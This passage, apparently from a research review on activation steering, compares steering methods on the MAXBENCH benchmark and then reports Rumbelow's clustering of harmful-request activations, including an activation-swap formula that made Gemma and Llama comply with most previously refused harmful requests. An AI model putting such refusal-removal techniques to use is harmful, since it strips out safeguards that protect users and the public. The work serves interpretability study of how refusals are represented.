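Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested steering on concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Steering towards "animals" should produce animals of many kinds, not just dogs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 writes 100 sentences for each member of a concept, such as one about the Great Pyramid that ends in "Egypt". The researchers drop the last word and save the activation just before it.
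2. Each of ten methods uses a shape to represent the concept, for example a direction, a flat subspace around a centre, or one region of a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA).
3. The researchers draw 30 random points from the shape and move the model's activation towards each one while the model answers five unrelated prompts.
4. A language model rates how well the answers express the concept, follow the prompt and read fluently, and lists the members they mention. Each rating runs from 0 to 2, and so does a diversity score based on the entropy of that list.

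The final score is the harmonic mean of the four ratings, so a single low rating lowers it more than it would an ordinary mean. Ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 4/(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1.14 and an ordinary mean of 1.63.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B, six concepts | Gemma-3-1B, days | Gemma-3-27B, days | Llama-3.1-8B, days | Qwen-3.5-4B, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences of class averages | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
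| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The MFA usually beat the SAE, as it had for Shafran and colleagues, but it failed on weekdays in Llama. Its regions in Llama tend to be broad, so perhaps none covered weekdays specifically. Both methods learn from general text and use labelled examples only to pick a region or features. Factor analysis also works without labels, but it is fitted only to activations from the concept, so it doesn't have to separate the concept from everything else the model represents. This easier task partly explains its lead over the MFA.

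The SAE's score is also hard to interpret because the benchmark samples around the origin and makes positive and negative amounts of each feature equally likely, although an SAE never uses a negative amount. The choice of centre mattered a great deal for the other methods. On Gemma-3-1B, sampling in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, as good as the MFA, without using any information about the concept's shape. This baseline did much worse on the other models, so the directions matter there as well as the centre. On the larger models, prompting generally did better than any of the steering methods.

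Steering shows that the model can turn a point in activation space into text about animals, but not that its activations pass near that point when it writes about animals without steering. The judge also mostly checks whether animals appear in the output, so a vector that only makes animal names more likely would score well.

To study refusals, Rumbelow clustered the last-token activations of 1,176 harmful requests and as many harmless ones, without labels, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat versions, at the layers that best separated the two kinds, 99 to 100 percent of the harmful requests were in clusters with no harmless ones. In the base versions, the share was at most 23 percent for Gemma and 53 percent for Llama. To check whether shared vocabulary explained the separation, she ran k-means on the words of the requests, with about the same number of clusters. Only 27 percent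 of the harmful requests were in purely harmful clusters, so much of the separation must come from something other than word overlap.

She then tested whether refusals depend on these regions. At one layer, the method removes the part of the activation that lies in the span of the harmful regions' means and substitutes the average harmless region's part:

$$x' = x - BB^\top(x-c) + BB^\top(\bar b-c)$$

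Here $c$ is the overall centre, $\bar b$ is the mean of the harmless regions, and the columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions that span the harmful means. For example, if $c$ is the origin, the span is the first coordinate axis, $x$ is (6, 2) and $\bar b$ is (−1, 5), the result is (−1, 2). Before the swap, both models refused all 32 test requests. After the swap at layer 14, a judge model rated 28 of Gemma's answers and 29 of Llama's as compliant. Removing the harmful part without substituting anything gave no compliance in Gemma and 34 percent in Llama. As controls, Rumbelow removed the part of the activation that lies along random directions, or along directions from the harmless regions, and neither model complied with any request. These controls also substituted nothing, so the fair comparison is with removal alone, where the harmful directions had more effect than the controls only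 in Llama.

The swap did not work best at the layers that separated the requests best, where only 22 percent of Gemma's answers and 16 percent of Llama's complied. When the unmodified Llama did comply with a harmful request, the request was still in a purely harmful region in 75 of 78 cases. The regions therefore track harmfulness even when the model doesn't act on it, and clean separation is a poor guide to where the output depends on them. The test used 32 requests per layer and one judge. Those requests were also in the data used to form the regions, though not in the data used to compute the means for the swap. The test also changes the span of all the harmful regions together, so it doesn't show that any single one matters. When Rumbelow used a coarse set of 203 regions to edit one attribute at a time, such as a city's country, the score for changing the intended attribute was only 0.06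 out of 1.
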